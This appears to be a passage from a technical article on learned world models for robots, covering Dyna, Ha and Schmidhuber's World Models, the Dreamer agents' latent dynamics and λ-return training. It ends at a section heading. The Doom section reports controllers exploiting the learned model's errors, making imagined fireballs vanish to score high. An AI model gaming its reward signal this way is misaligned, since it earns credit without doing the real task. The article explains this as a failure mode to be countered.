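# World models and imagined rollouts in robotics, from Dreamer to object-centric latent dynamics

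## What a world model is and why a robot would practise in one

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states, and often rewards, from past ones and the actions taken. A robot can use it to estimate the result of an action without carrying it out. This lets the robot compare several possible movements before making one, or learn a whole behaviour from predicted experience before trying it on real objects.

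Companies also use the term more loosely, for video generators and explorable game worlds. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun complaining that it is turning into a buzzword. LeCun's own definition, something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", is close to the one roboticists need. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, give a stricter definition, under which the system must estimate how the external world changes over time and, for manipulation, must do so under the robot's own interventions. An object detector does not qualify because it describes only the present.

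### The robot's problem

A robot arm mounted over a table might have the task of picking up the one red block among several blue and green ones. Many times a second, the arm receives an observation, which consists of a camera image and its own joint angles, and outputs an action, which is a small movement of the joints and gripper. A reward is a number that scores each step, in this case 1 when the red block leaves the table and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward.

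What these methods maximise is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₖ is the reward k steps from now and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, lifting the block 20 steps from now contributes about 0.36 to the return, and lifting it 40 steps from now only about 0.13, so a quick pick beats a slow one. The policy, or actor, is the function that chooses an action from the current state. The value function, or critic, estimates the discounted reward still to come from a state under the current policy. It should be high when the gripper has closed around the red block and near zero when that block has rolled out of reach. Neither is a world model, since neither predicts what the table will look like next.

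A single observation seldom shows the whole state. A blue block may hide the red one, and a still image does not show how fast a block is sliding. Engineers call this partial observability. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formal treatment. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it from past actions and observations. The policy then acts on the belief. In practice, a compact feature vector usually replaces the full distribution.

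### The price of real trials

A model-free method improves the policy or value function directly from trials, without learning to predict the next observation. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and misses, the robot becomes less likely to repeat that action. It has to make another physical attempt to find out what would have happened if the gripper had closed a centimetre to the right.

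Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured how long such attempts take on a small self-built arm. The arm carried a cube into a tray and then back out, so each success set up the next attempt. In a first unattended session of ten minutes, it made 11 attempts and succeeded in six. Successes took 18 to 40 seconds, while failures could run to the cap of about 48 seconds and took up 56% of the time the policies were driving the arm. At that pace, 10,000 attempts would take about six days of continuous running. These policies had already learned from human demonstrations, and an arm that started from random movements would presumably waste far more of its time.

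Resets add to the work of practising on a real robot. Inside the loop, the cube-placing policy at first failed five times out of five because each attempt began wherever the last had ended. It recovered only when the researchers made the arm return to its home pose between attempts. If the cube is knocked out of reach, a person has to put it back. Human supervisors can also speed up learning by taking over when a robot is about to go wrong, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) points out that fatigue and expense then limit how long training can run.

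Practising on a real robot can also damage the hardware. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a small legged robot trained by exploring needed its screws tightened and sometimes its motors replaced. Manipulation also requires contact, so a half-trained policy can break the robot or whatever it touches. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) lists this danger alongside a more basic limit, which is that a physical robot cannot practise faster than real time.

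The usual remedy is a simulator, a program in which engineers write the physics by hand. Simulators work well for many tasks. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute robust four-legged walking and drone-racing policies that beat human champions to simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel. Simulators are less accurate about contact. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two surfaces can switch between sticking and slipping. To save computation, simulators replace these effects with point contacts and simplified friction laws, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip with a real robot.

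Soft materials are even harder to simulate. *SimWeaver* (2026), a system for training robots to handle cloth, turns off the simulated fabric's collisions with itself in a zone around each gripper jaw to keep the contact stable. The resulting policies showed no measurable loss when moved to real robots. Engineers can therefore get round the difficulty, but each workaround takes expertise and tends to fit one kind of task. A learned world model replaces this manual work with data. It can learn how blocks slide and topple from recordings of them doing so. The model will make errors of its own, particularly about events that the recordings do not contain.

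### Two uses of a learned model

One way for the arm to use a world model of its table is to search for a good sequence of actions when it needs to act. The program proposes a few hundred short sequences, predicts where each would lead, discards those that would knock the red block away and starts on the best of the rest. This is usually done with model predictive control, in which the robot executes only the first part of the sequence and then plans again from what it observes.

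The other use is to train a policy beforehand. The policy practises inside the model and improves by reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards, a procedure known as imagination training. On the real table, it then chooses each action without search. The Dreamer agents work this way. Search takes computation at every move, but a robot that uses it can switch to the green block as soon as someone changes the reward. A trained policy reacts quickly but needs more training before it can pursue a different goal.

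An imagined rollout is a trajectory that a world model predicts without the robot's arm moving. The model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, which need not be an image. The program then feeds that prediction back into the model with the next action. Repeating this for 15 passes produces a 15-step trajectory.

Some world models predict images pixel by pixel. Others first compress each observation into a latent state, a compact set of numbers, and predict only how those numbers change. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, while a latent state may have a few dozen. Wang and colleagues describe the trade-offs. People can inspect predicted video, and existing robot policies can take it as input, but the model uses capacity on lighting and texture, and a convincing video may still show an impossible grasp. Latent rollouts take much less computation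 to generate and search, but a person cannot easily tell whether a latent state still contains what matters, such as where the red block is.

### From Dyna to "World Models"

Both uses go back to around 1990. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training a controller using a recurrent neural network, which has a running memory, to predict the consequences of the controller's actions. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) used a learned model for search. One network proposed a plan, and gradient descent through a chain of copies of the world model improved it. The paper tried the method on a robotics application and on balancing a pole. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) described Dyna, which learns alternately from the real world and from a learned model of it.

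The simplest version, Dyna-Q, keeps a table of estimates Q(S, A), the discounted return to expect after taking action A in state S. A real step that yields reward R and next state S′ triggers the update

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

The bracketed term is the new estimate minus the old one. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the best next action, and α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. Dyna-Q also records in its model that taking action A in state S led to reward R and next state S′. It then draws n remembered transitions from the model and applies the same update to each, as if it had just happened.

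Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* describes an agent learning a maze of 47 states in which only the goal gives a reward. With plain model-free learning, the agent needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal behaviour. With five updates from a model after each real step it needed about five episodes, and with 50 updates it needed three. In the second episode, the model-free agent learns just one more step of the route, counting back from the goal, while updates from the model extend what the agent has learned back through most of the maze before it has moved far from the start.

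The same chapter shows what happens when the model is wrong. After the experimenters blocked a short path, the agents ran into the barrier, corrected their models and eventually found the way round. When a new shortcut opened instead, two of the three agents never discovered it, because their models contained no shortcut and more planning only made them less likely to look. An agent can correct a model that overestimates a reward by trying to collect that reward in the real world, but it may never correct a model that underestimates one.

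A table works for a maze with 47 states but is impractical for camera images. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the approach to video-game pixels with a three-part agent. A vision network compresses each frame into a short vector z. A recurrent memory network with hidden state h predicts a probability distribution over the next vector, P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), which the program can sample from. A small linear controller, the policy, maps z and h to an action a. They trained the first two parts on 10,000 recorded runs of an agent acting at random, then found good controller weights with an evolution strategy, which tries many settings and generates new ones from the best.

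In the car-racing game, z had 32 numbers and the controller had only 867 parameters. Solving the task required an average score of 900 over 100 tracks. A controller given only z scored 632 and wobbled through sharp corners, while one given both z and h scored 906. The best earlier entry had scored 838. This controller learned in the real game, and the world model only supplied its inputs. Popular accounts sometimes miss this. For example, *世界模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, describes the racing agent as practising in a dream.

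The second experiment used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, and the task counts as solved at 750. Here the memory network also predicted whether the player would die, so it could stand in for the game. The controller trained entirely in this dream, on imagined latent states and without any frames, and then moved to the real game.

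Early controllers learned to move in ways that made fireballs fizzle out inside the model or stopped the monsters from firing. This is called model exploitation, where a controller gains high predicted reward from a model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by adding noise through a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model samples the next latent state. They trained controllers at five temperatures.

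| Temperature | Mean survival in the model (steps) | Mean survival in the real game (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired. The controller scored almost the maximum of 2,100 in the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which averages 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it survived 1,092 steps in the real game, well past the threshold, though with a standard deviation of 556. The method still depended on the real game, because the model had learned from 10,000 real runs and only real scores could show which temperature was best. Dyna's agents kept acting in the real maze, so they found out when their models' predictions were too optimistic. This controller had no such check until its training was over.

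### The object question

Ha and Schmidhuber also noticed that the compressed state did not reliably preserve the number of monsters. The controller still worked, probably because dodging depends on where the fireballs are and hardly at all on how many monsters there are.

Model errors matter more when the robot has to pick out the red block. A holistic latent encodes the whole table in one undivided state, and a small block covers so few pixels that losing it may add little to the model's training error. Suppose the gripper nudges a blue block against the red one in an imagined rollout, and two steps later the blocks have swapped colours or merged. A policy that trains on this rollout is rewarded for a grasp that would lift the wrong block from the real table.

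An object-centric latent gives each block its own part of the state, such as a vector called a slot, so that the red block's colour and position can stay together as the model predicts future states. This can fail if one slot captures two touching blocks or if two slots swap blocks partway through a rollout. It is an open question whether dividing the state this way makes imagined rollouts better match the results of the same actions on the real table, and whether an arm that learns from them picks up the red block more often.

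## How Dreamer learns a compact state and predicts the next one

The Dreamer agents use a holistic latent, and their world model is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the RSSM as part of an agent named PlaNet. PlaNet uses the model to search for good actions and Dreamer uses it to train a policy, but both predict the future in the same way. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 later changed the form of the state and the loss used to learn it.

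### The parts of the model

An RSSM describes the scene at time step t with two vectors. The deterministic state hₜ follows exactly from the previous state and action. The stochastic state zₜ is a sample from a probability distribution, so the same past can lead to different values. In DreamerV3, six neural networks compute and use these vectors. Below, xₜ is the camera image, ~ means "sampled from" and a hat marks a prediction.

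- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Prior: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Encoder, which gives the posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Reward head: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continuation head: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Suppose the robot arm pushes the red block. The sequence model, a recurrent network, combines the previous state with the push to produce hₜ. The prior uses only hₜ to predict a distribution over the stochastic state zₜ before the new image arrives. The encoder uses both hₜ and the new image to produce a second distribution, the posterior, which is usually narrower because the image shows where the block went. The decoder reconstructs the image from hₜ and zₜ, and the reward head predicts the reward from the same pair. The continuation head, which PlaNet lacked, predicts whether the episode continues or ends, for instance because the block has fallen off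 the table.

During an imagined rollout there are no images, so Dreamer samples ẑₜ from the prior, feeds it to the sequence model with the next action, and repeats. It doesn't need the decoder, because the reward head and the policy take the latent state as input.

### Why the state has two parts

The deterministic part serves as memory. If a blue block hides the red one for ten steps, the state has to retain the red block's position through ten updates. In a purely stochastic model, every update adds sampling noise. The network could in principle learn to set the noise to zero for the numbers that matter, but Hafner and colleagues point out that training may not find this solution. The model also needs memory to estimate speed, which is hard to recover. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) decoded physical quantities from latent states, with errors of 0–7% for positions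 in most conditions and 3–22% for velocities. Models trained on images did much worse on velocity than models trained on the simulator's true state.

The stochastic part lets the model represent several possible futures. A tall block may topple left or right after the same push, but a deterministic network makes only one prediction, which may be a blurred average of the two. The PlaNet paper also argues that a planner can more easily exploit the errors of a deterministic model. This fits Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, in which controllers trained in a noisier model did better in the real game.

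To test both parts, the PlaNet team compared the full model with a purely deterministic one and a purely stochastic one on six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, swinging a ball into a cup and making a two-legged figure walk. Both parts helped on all six, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn. The researchers suggested that the tasks look random to the agent because the start of each episode is partly hidden from it, and that noise may also give plans a safety margin. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Because the agent searched for actions instead of using a trained policy, the results also do not directly show how much a trained policy needs the noise.

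The team then froze the model and trained small networks to read the simulator's true positions and velocities from states predicted without images. The networks recovered most of this information, and it stayed accurate for longer than the planner needed. But none of the six tasks contained several similar objects that a model could mix up.

### The training loss

For a recorded sequence of images, actions and rewards, PlaNet's training minimises

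L = Σₜ { −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)] }

with each zₜ sampled from the posterior. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder gives the real image a high probability. PlaNet's decoder outputs a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance, so this amounts to the squared difference between real and reconstructed pixels. The second term does the same for the reward.

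The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the prior gives "topples left" and "topples right" 50% each, and the posterior, which uses the image, gives left 100%, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the prior had given left only 1%, the divergence would be 4.6 nats.

The reconstruction loss pushes the model to put as much of the image as possible into zₜ, while the KL term penalises whatever the prior failed to predict. This penalty doesn't apply to anything the model can carry forward in hₜ, so remembering where the hidden red block is lowers the loss. The image can reach the state only through the sampled zₜ. If the image had a direct route to the decoder, the model could reconstruct it well without learning to predict.

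Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model gives to the recorded data, but computing this means integrating over every possible sequence of latent states. Minimising L instead raises a standard lower bound on the log of that probability. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality and needs only samples from the encoder.

The KL term in this loss trains the prior to predict only one step ahead, but a rollout chains many such predictions. The PlaNet paper tested a remedy called latent overshooting, which also compares predictions made several steps earlier with the posterior. It helped some other architectures but slightly lowered the RSSM's performance, so the final agent doesn't use it.

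### Discrete latents and KL balancing

PlaNet and the first Dreamer used Gaussian distributions for the stochastic state. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which replaced them with 32 categorical variables, each of which takes one of 32 classes. A sample can be written as a vector of 1,024 zeros and ones, with exactly 32 ones.

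A Gaussian has a single peak, so it is a poor fit for a block that may fall either way. It is also a poor fit for abrupt changes, such as an enemy vanishing from the screen. Categorical variables can put probability on separate outcomes without putting any on the states in between. The DreamerV2 paper lists this as one of several hypotheses for why categorical variables improved performance, along with the sparsity of the vector and easier optimisation, but does not establish which is correct.

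Choosing a class is a jump, so it has no useful gradient. DreamerV2 uses a trick called straight-through estimation, which computes

sample + probabilities − sg(probabilities)

where sg, for stop-gradient, tells the training program to treat a quantity as a constant. The two probability terms cancel, so the model works with the sample itself, but gradients still flow through the term outside sg. The resulting gradient is biased but cheap to compute.

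The second change concerns the KL term, which pulls the prior toward the posterior and the posterior toward the prior. Early in training the prior is poor, and moving the posterior toward it discards information about the image. KL balancing weights the two directions differently:

0.8 · KL[sg(q) ‖ p] + 0.2 · KL[q ‖ sg(p)]

Here q is the posterior and p is the prior. The first part improves the prior, and the second makes the posterior more predictable. Together they adjust the prior, which generates the imagined rollouts, more than the posterior.

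The researchers removed these features one at a time and trained each version on 55 Atari games. In the table, a score of 1 would mean matching or beating the human world record in every game, since results above a record count as 1.

| Version of DreamerV2 | Mean score | Games better / worse / tied against the full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | – |
| Rewards do not shape the latent state | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
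| Gaussian instead of categorical latents | 0.19 | 8 / 42 / 5 |
| No KL balancing | 0.16 | 6 / 44 / 5 |
| Images do not shape the latent state | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

Both changes helped in most games. Some of the benefit of categorical latents may be specific to Atari, where objects often appear and disappear between frames, which blocks on a table seldom do.

### Free bits, symlog and two-hot targets

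DreamerV2 still needed different settings for different kinds of task, multiplying the KL loss by 0.1 for Atari and by 1 for continuous control. Detailed 3D scenes need a strong KL penalty to remove the many details irrelevant to the task, but in a simple game a few pixels may decide the outcome, and a strong penalty could erase them. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) designed DreamerV3 to run on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

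DreamerV3 splits the KL term into a dynamics loss with weight 1 and a representation loss with weight 0.1:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The maximum implements a technique called free bits. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat, both losses are constant and contribute no gradient, so training concentrates on reconstruction and reward. Without this floor, the model could make its future trivial to predict by encoding almost nothing about the image. PlaNet had already used a floor of 3 nats. Combining the floor with a small representation loss made it possible to use the same loss weights for simple games and detailed 3D worlds.

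The KL loss also spiked occasionally in early experiments. It can grow without limit when the prior assigns almost no probability to an outcome that then occurs. DreamerV3 therefore mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical distribution. With 64 classes, each class has a probability of at least about 0.00016, which limits the divergence to roughly 8.8 nats per variable.

Another difficulty is scale. One task may give rewards of 0 or 1 and another rewards in the thousands, and sensor readings vary just as widely. Training on the squared error of large numbers can become unstable, and a running normalisation keeps changing the targets. For sensor readings, DreamerV3 uses the function

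symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1,000 into about 6.9 and −1,000 into about −6.9 but leaves 0.01 almost unchanged. The encoder receives the transformed readings, and the decoder learns to predict them. The inverse function, symexp, restores the original scale.

The network predicts rewards by outputting probabilities over a fixed row of bins, spaced by symexp from about −485 million to 485 million. Its prediction is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. The training target is a two-hot vector, which is zero except at the two bins on either side of the true value. If these were at 0 and 1.72, a reward of 1 would put weight 0.42 on the lower bin and 0.58 on the upper, since 0.58 × 1.72 ≈ 1. The loss compares only probabilities, so a reward of 1,000 does not produce larger gradients than a reward of 1.

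Dreamer also starts training with the reward head's output weights set to zero, so all bins have equal probability and the first predicted reward is 0. With random starting weights, the head sometimes predicted large rewards that did not exist, which slowed early learning. The critic uses the same bins and also starts with output weights of zero.

Each of these techniques improved average performance across 14 test tasks. The KL objective helped most, followed by normalising the returns used to train the policy, and then by the two-hot targets. Each technique was critical for some tasks but made little difference to others, as expected for techniques that address separate problems.

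### One image and one action through the model

DreamerV3 comes in sizes from 12 million to 400 million parameters. The table shows one step of the 200-million-parameter model for an arm whose action is four numbers, three for moving the gripper and one for opening or closing it. Every size has the same number of categorical variables, which *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) gives as 32.

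| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | previous h (8,192 numbers), previous z (2,048), action (4) | new h (8,192) |
| Prior | h | 32 distributions over 64 classes |
| Encoder | h and a 64 × 64 colour image (12,288) | 32 distributions over 64 classes; one draw from each gives z (2,048 digits, 32 of them ones) |
| Decoder | h and z (10,240) | reconstructed image (12,288) |
| Reward head | h and z | probabilities over the bins, averaged to one number |
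| Continuation head | h and z | one probability |

The encoder's convolutional layers repeatedly halve the image's resolution until it is 4 by 4, and further layers combine the result with h. The sequence model divides its 8,192 units into eight blocks of 1,024, which cuts each recurrent weight matrix from about 67 million numbers to 8.4 million.

This latent state has 10,240 numbers, nearly as many as the image, but it is compact in how little information it takes from each image. The sample z consists of 32 choices among 64 classes. Each choice carries at most 6 bits, so z can carry at most 192 bits from an image that occupies 98,304. The rest of the state is computed from earlier samples and actions. PlaNet's state was far smaller, with 200 deterministic and 30 stochastic numbers. DreamerV3 did as well on simulated control tasks with 12 million parameters as with 200 million, so a large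 state is not always necessary.

### What pixel reconstruction buys and costs

DreamerV2's latent state depends heavily on image reconstruction. When the image loss no longer shaped it, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.01, while removing the influence of rewards hardly mattered. DreamerV3 also relied on reconstruction. An arm learning to lift the red block receives a reward of 0 at almost every step until its first success, but each image gives the model 12,288 numbers to predict. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced Dreamer, found that reconstruction did better on most tasks than a contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each latent state to its own image among others. The decoder that reconstructs the images also lets people see what the model predicts.

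The main drawback is that the reconstruction loss gives a pixel of tabletop the same weight as a pixel of the red block. A block 4 pixels wide and 4 high covers only 16 of the image's 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, which its paper tentatively attributes to the ball occupying a single pixel. The model also spends capacity on reproducing irrelevant moving backgrounds. *TaskSense* (2026) addresses this by selecting task-relevant content before encoding, but it keeps the decoder.

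Other recent robot models also reconstruct images. *DreamMimic* (2026), a system for robots that walk and handle objects, uses an RSSM that predicts contacts and object states as well, with labels from a simulator. *DreamFormer* (2026), which learns manipulation from language instructions, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer but keeps categorical latents. It has one decoder for each of its two cameras and does not use the decoders in imagined rollouts.

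### Training without a decoder

Deleting the decoder can cause collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to nearly the same latent state. The prior can then predict that state perfectly, so the KL loss is low even though the state is useless. Many decoder-free agents, including a 2025 transformer model by Burchi and Timofte, prevent this with data augmentation. Their training shifts images at random and teaches the model to give the original and shifted versions similar representations. However, a shift can push a small object out of the picture.

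Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, replaced DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with one that needs neither a decoder nor augmentation, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. A linear layer maps the latent state to a vector k of the same length as the encoder's image features e. The new loss is

L_BT = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the i-th entry of k and the j-th entry of e across a training batch. The first sum pushes matching entries to vary together. A collapsed state does not vary at all, so it incurs the full penalty. The second sum discourages different entries from repeating the same information.

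R2-Dreamer took 4.4 hours to train on a simulated walking task, against 7.0 for the team's own version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for the official one. It was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 simulated manipulation tasks. Its clear advantage was on five tasks in which the researchers had shrunk the important objects, for instance reducing a ball to a twelfth of its size. Adding random shifts made it worse on those tasks, which supports the concern about augmentation. The team did not test moving backgrounds, but Li (2026) did in *Contrastive World Models*, using a decoder-free model with a contrastive loss. Li's model matched Dreamer in plain scenes and substantially outperformed it in scenes with distracting objects or video backgrounds.

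Results are more mixed in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) trained the deterministic state to predict the encoder's features for the incoming image. Its agent scored 16.2% on a measure that favours discovering new achievements, against 14.5% for DreamerV3, but the difference was not statistically significant, and its total reward was lower, at 9.8 against 11.7. With neither a decoder nor this prediction loss, the score was 3.2%. Two earlier decoder-free agents, MuDreamer and DreamerPro, scored 7.3% and 4.7%. A decoder-free model can therefore come close to DreamerV3 in this game, but only with a suitable replacement for the reconstruction loss.

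Bredis and colleagues also predict the next image's features, using a small transformer that reads the history of states and actions. On four navigation tasks that require memory, their agent clearly beat DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer at equal model size. Most of the gain disappeared when they removed the transformer or trained it to match the current image instead of the next one. On standard control tasks, the agents performed about equally well.

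Bredis and colleagues afterwards trained a separate decoder on the latent states to see what they contained. In their example images, an object that mattered for the task would appear in the reconstruction from DreamerV3 or R2-Dreamer at one step and fade at a later one, although the scene had not changed. Their own model kept the object in the reconstruction. If the red block faded from the state, an imagined grasp would have no block to close on. However, these are selected images from navigation tasks, and they leave open whether a model trained without reconstruction can match one trained with it when fine visual detail matters.

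## How a policy learns from imagined rollouts

Dreamer trains an actor network and a critic network on top of the RSSM. Both take the latent state s = (h, z) as input and learn from imagined rollouts. *Dream to Control* introduced this procedure, and DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 kept its overall structure.

### One update, step by step

The numbers below are those of the original Dreamer.

1. Draw 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each from the stored experience. The encoder turns them into 2,500 latent states, and the world model trains on the same sequences.
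2. From each of these states, sample an action from the actor, let the RSSM predict the next latent state, and repeat for 15 steps.
3. Predict the reward and the value of every imagined state.
4. Combine these predictions into an estimated return for each imagined state, called the λ-return (lambda-return).
5. Move the critic's estimates toward the λ-returns.
6. Adjust the actor so that its actions lead to higher λ-returns.
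7. After 100 such updates, run the actor in the real environment for one episode and add the recording to the stored experience.

Each update produces 37,500 imagined steps, which would take a robot arm acting ten times a second just over an hour to carry out. In DreamerV2's Atari experiments, Hafner and colleagues trained each policy on 468 billion imagined states but only 50 million real inputs.

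Starting from recorded states lets the actor train on every stage of a task. Some rollouts begin with the gripper far from the red block and others just before it closes, so the actor can improve its grasp without first reaching the block. It also ensures that each rollout begins in a situation the robot has encountered. In the first two versions of Dreamer, the world model stays fixed during steps 2 to 6, so the actor cannot raise its return by changing the model's predictions.

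Step 7 exposes any grasp that works only in the model, because the next real episode records its failure. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller had no such check during training. The original Dreamer starts with five episodes of random actions and later adds random noise to the actor's choices to keep the recordings varied. Some robot systems omit step 7. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) fits a model to recorded data, holds it fixed, and trains the policy entirely on the model's rollouts.

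The replay ratio sets how many recorded steps DreamerV3 trains on for each new step it collects. The ratio was 32 for the full Atari benchmark and 512 for simulated control, so DreamerV3 trained on each recorded step from a control task about 512 times. Higher ratios improved results in the two environments where Hafner and colleagues varied the ratio, but they require more computation.

### How the critic extends a short rollout

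A 15-step rollout may end long before a robot arm lifts a block. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 1 at every step forever would give a discounted return of about 333, and the first 15 steps would supply less than 15 of that. An actor trained only on the rewards inside the rollout would get little training signal to start reaching for a distant block.

The critic's estimate at the end of a rollout stands in for the rewards that would come later. The critic learns these estimates first for states near the reward, then for earlier ones. Rollouts that begin just before a successful grasp contain the reward, so the critic learns to give their starting states a high value. A rollout that begins 15 steps earlier can then end in one of those states and receive that value, even though it contains no reward. Updates from Dyna's model spread information back through a maze in much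 the same way.

Dreamer could use just one reward and then the critic's estimate, or all 15 rewards and then the estimate. The λ-return blends every length in between:

Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γcₜ₊₁[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

At the last imagined state, R equals the critic's value v. The term rₜ₊₁ is the predicted reward on reaching state t + 1, and cₜ₊₁ is the continuation head's prediction, which removes nearly all later reward when it is near 0. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, each return uses one predicted reward and the critic's value for the next state. At λ = 1, it uses every remaining reward in the rollout and the critic's value only for the last state.

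A low λ makes the return depend heavily on the critic, which is inaccurate early in training. A high λ makes it depend on a long chain of sampled actions and predicted states, so it varies more between rollouts. All three Dreamers use λ = 0.95. With a horizon of 15, the full 15-step estimate gets about 49% of the weight in the return from the first state, and the one-step estimate gets 5%.

*Dream to Control* tested the critic's contribution by training an actor without one, using only the rewards within the horizon. It also compared Dreamer with PlaNet, which searches for actions instead of learning a policy. With a horizon of 20, Dreamer outperformed both alternatives on 16 of 20 simulated control tasks and tied on the other four. The alternatives could make a figure walk, where progress brings reward almost immediately, but failed on tasks with later rewards, such as swinging up a two-link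 pendulum. The critic also made Dreamer's results much less sensitive to the length of the rollout.

The critic trains on targets that contain its own estimates, so its errors can compound. DreamerV2 computes the targets with an older copy of the critic, refreshed every 100 updates. DreamerV3 uses the current critic but also pulls its predictions toward those of a copy whose parameters are a slow moving average of the critic's past parameters. It also trains the critic on recorded sequences, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones, so the critic learns from real rewards where the reward head is unreliable.

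### A three-step example

Suppose an imagined rollout begins at state 0 and passes through states 1, 2 and 3. The predicted rewards for reaching these three states are 0, 0 and 1, because the gripper lifts the red block at the end. The critic gives the three states values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, λ is 0.5, and the episode continues throughout. We calculate the returns backwards from state 3, where the return is the critic's value of 0.5.

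| Starting state | Calculation | λ-return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.45) | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.92) | 0.60 |

The return from state 0 is also a weighted average of three simpler estimates. One step followed by the critic's value gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Two steps give 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.49, and all three give 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 0.5 = 1.17. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the average is again 0.60. Only the longest estimate includes the reward for the lift, and the critic's low values for states 1 and 2 pull the average down.

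A mistake by the reward head changes these targets:

| Predicted rewards | From state 2 | From state 1 | From state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (correct) | 1.45 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0, 0 (misses the lift) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 0, 1, 1 (false reward at state 2) | 1.45 | 1.92 | 1.05 |

If γλ = 0.45, an error of 1 in a predicted reward changes the return from the state just before it by 1, the return one step earlier by 0.45, and the return two steps earlier by about 0.20. With DreamerV3's settings, γλ is about 0.95, so an error in the last reward of a 15-step rollout still changes the first return by 47% of the error. Repeated training makes this worse because the critic learns from the wrong returns, and its values then carry the error to states whose rollouts never reach the mistaken reward.

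Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, distinguish random from systematic reward errors. They prove that when the actor is trained with REINFORCE, a standard method, independent errors that average to zero leave the expected update unchanged. Such errors make individual updates noisier, but more rollouts reduce that noise. A systematic error generally changes the expected update, and adding rollouts does not correct the change. If a reward head gives a lifted blue block the reward meant for the red one, it will probably do so every time, which makes the error systematic.

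Timor and colleagues also bound how much model errors can change a policy's return. If the model predicts states perfectly and no predicted reward is wrong by more than ε, a policy's return in the model differs from its real return by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.997, an error of 0.01 at every step could shift the return by up to 3.3 in the worst case. In 525 numerical tests of the full bound, which also allows for errors in the predicted states, the median difference between the two returns was 1.5% of the bound.

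### Two ways to train the actor

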